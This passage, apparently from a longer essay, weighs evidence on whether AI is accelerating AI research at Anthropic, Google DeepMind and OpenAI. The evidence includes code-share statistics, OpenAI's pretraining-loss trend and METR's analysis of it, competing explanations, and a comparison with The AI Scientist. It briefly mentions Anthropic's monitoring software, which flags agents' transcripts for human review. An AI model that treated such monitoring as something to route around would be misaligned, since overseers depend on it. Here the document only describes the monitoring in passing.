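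ITHome reports that Anthropic's safety monitoring software, which examines agents' completed work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of them go to a person. This may be a sensible way to catch dangerous behaviour, but it would be a poor way to find out which of 100,000 experiments had measured the wrong thing.

### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

In the safety report for its model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning the whole process from idea to finished model. It also found that AI was automating some components while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power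 and organisational investment.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) summarises the same report's figures for coding. AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did about three quarters or more of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

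These percentages are compatible because they count different things. If AI wrote almost all of a change but an engineer corrected it four times, the change belongs to both the 91% and the 88%. According to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), a change counts as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, and 11.9% of changes met that standard.

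That line is rather arbitrary. A change that AI essentially made alone doesn't count as autonomous if it took three short prompts, so the 88% may exaggerate how much engineers still do. But the autonomous 12% probably includes many small, routine changes, and a count of changes gives a corrected comment the same weight as a redesigned training program. In either case, the person who asked for the change had already decided it was worth making.

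In an interview on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Here the term meant AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, which is much weaker than AI that does so without people. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. It also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, so chips could explain much of the faster pace of releases.

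Kavukcuoglu's statement and the October report could both be right. If improvements get harder to find as AI models get better, a usual assumption in growth models of research, progress would slow down without help, so AI could be contributing a lot and only keeping the pace steady. AI's contribution may also have grown between September's data and the interview, or an executive's account given while talking about new products may have been more generous than the account in a safety report. DeepMind could settle this by updating the October analysis with the later models. Until then, the report is better evidence than the interview because it compares progress with an earlier trend.

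According to Huxiu, the day after the interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one. The proposal shows that Amodei takes this feedback seriously, but it does not measure how strong the feedback is.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's data concern the models themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of N tokens,

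loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and Σ adds up the logarithms. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower value is better for both.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, which cover 13 models tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

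Standard scaling laws predict a gradual slowdown, so something did change. A lower loss is also a better sign of progress than a count of code, since the company can only get it by producing a model that predicts better. But it does not show what made the model better, and the later line covers less than a year of releases.

A sevenfold change in loss also does not mean that AI progress as a whole went seven times as fast. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to reason through problems, write code and act as assistants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time therefore came after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes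 that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

So the old trend made OpenAI's progress look slower than it was, which makes the new trend look more dramatic. Broader measures of capability have not turned upwards in the same way. On 5 December METR offered a tentative explanation, which the Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before they answer, so a model with a much better loss might improve less on difficult tasks than its loss suggests. METR calls this a hypothesis and says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its main reports.

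Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve, which falls over time like OpenAI's. Curves from more companies would help show whether the whole industry changed course in 2026 or mainly OpenAI did.

### Other explanations for the drop

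A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an explanation that does not need AI researchers at all. It has three steps:

- For about two years, OpenAI had failed to make larger pretraining runs work.
- It solved those problems around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman, a co-founder, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.
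- OpenAI then had far more computing power than its pretraining had been using, and could train several larger models in quick succession.

The timing fits this account, since Gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put a company's largest training runs at three to four months. Gw does not claim that the account is certainly true, but thinks anyone who credits AI with the speed-up should first have to rule it out, which seems right. If the speed-up came from a backlog of human research and unused chips, loss should fall more slowly again once those run out, whereas a speed-up that came from AI should continue as the models improve.

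Both could be partly true, since the people who cleared the backlog presumably had AI write much of their code. OpenAI could help narrow this down by publishing how much computing power went into each model. If GPT-6.2 used ten times as much as GPT-5.2, larger runs would explain much of the drop. If it used about the same amount, better methods would have to explain it, and the next question would be who found them. Lorica reports that Pachocki forecasts a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms that could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

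Part of the drop might also come from how OpenAI measured it. The company admits that the held-out sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new one produces longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and loss per token rises even when the model is no worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, it would hide some of the improvement before 2026 and make the earlier line too flat, but it could not make loss fall faster after February 2026.

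The sample also consists entirely of code. A company that trained its newer models on more code, or on code more like its own, would get a lower loss on this test without an equal improvement on other text.

The cause of Anthropic's faster progress is similarly hard to identify. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compares Anthropic with OpenAI on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, because they were not yet good enough. When Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, many people attributed the change to coding agents. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

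The data for single companies are sparse, as nostalgebraist says, but this is a good argument. OpenAI also had coding agents in late 2025. If coding agents doubled Anthropic's rate, OpenAI's rate should have risen a second time, and on this reading of the index it did not.

### Agents in a company and agents on their own

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use AI in research programmes with large human staffs, and they eventually find out whether a change was good by training a model with it. The AI Scientist worked alone during its runs, and reviewers judged it by its papers. An agent could do very well in one setting and badly in the other.

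A company could find an AI agent indispensable even if people who read the papers it wrote alone would consider it a poor scientist. Suppose a research project has six stages of equal length. An agent does five of them perfectly, but in the sixth it correctly judges whether the experiment answers the question only one time in ten. Working alone, it would deliver one sound project in ten. If a person at the company took over the judging, the agent would still do five sixths of the work.

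The weaknesses of The AI Scientist's papers are therefore poor evidence that AI cannot speed up research at a frontier company. A colleague could have caught many of the system's faults in an afternoon, including test questions that also appeared in the training data. It also ran on 2024 models and had an hour for each experiment, while the companies' figures describe 2026 models working on the companies' own code.

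Acceptance at a workshop is no better as evidence. The accepted paper's method only had to seem reasonable to try, and nobody was going to build anything with it. A company that adopts a faulty training method ends up with a worse model, and its own tests and customers have a good chance of exposing the problem. That check is slow and expensive, and it can miss one bad change among hundreds of good ones, but it tests whether the idea works, and the workshop reviewers had no such check.

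It is just as hard to draw conclusions about The AI Scientist from the companies' reports. Anthropic's staff choose the goals and can discard whatever Claude gets wrong, so a high share of code or tasks does not mean that Claude could complete a project by itself. Sakana AI's team also discarded most of its system's output, which weakened the demonstration of autonomy but would not matter to a company that only wants a better model. A lack of speedup in a company's research also proves little about the agents' abilities. DeepMind's steady trend could reflect a shortage of computing power for experiments, which would hold back excellent researchers too.

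One test of stand-alone agents comes closer to what the companies hope for. After the shadow evaluations, in which agents tried to answer the questions of unpublished papers, the researchers gave the logs of their pilot runs to Claude Fable 5 and asked it to repair the scaffold. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model made the same kind of mistake it was supposed to fix. It gave too much weight to a single sample and replaced some rules of thumb with others without fixing the underlying failures. An engineer reviewing the change at a company could have sent it back, and the next version might have been useful, but an automatic loop without a good test would have kept the change.

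Among company measures, the closest match to how The AI Scientist works is AL5, the top level of the scale Anthropic used. In August 2026, Anthropic found none of its measured work at that level. The AI Scientist's runs came close to it more than a year earlier, since nobody changed the ideas, code or text once a run had begun. By this standard, The AI Scientist was more autonomous than Claude is at Anthropic, but it contributed far less to the development of AI.
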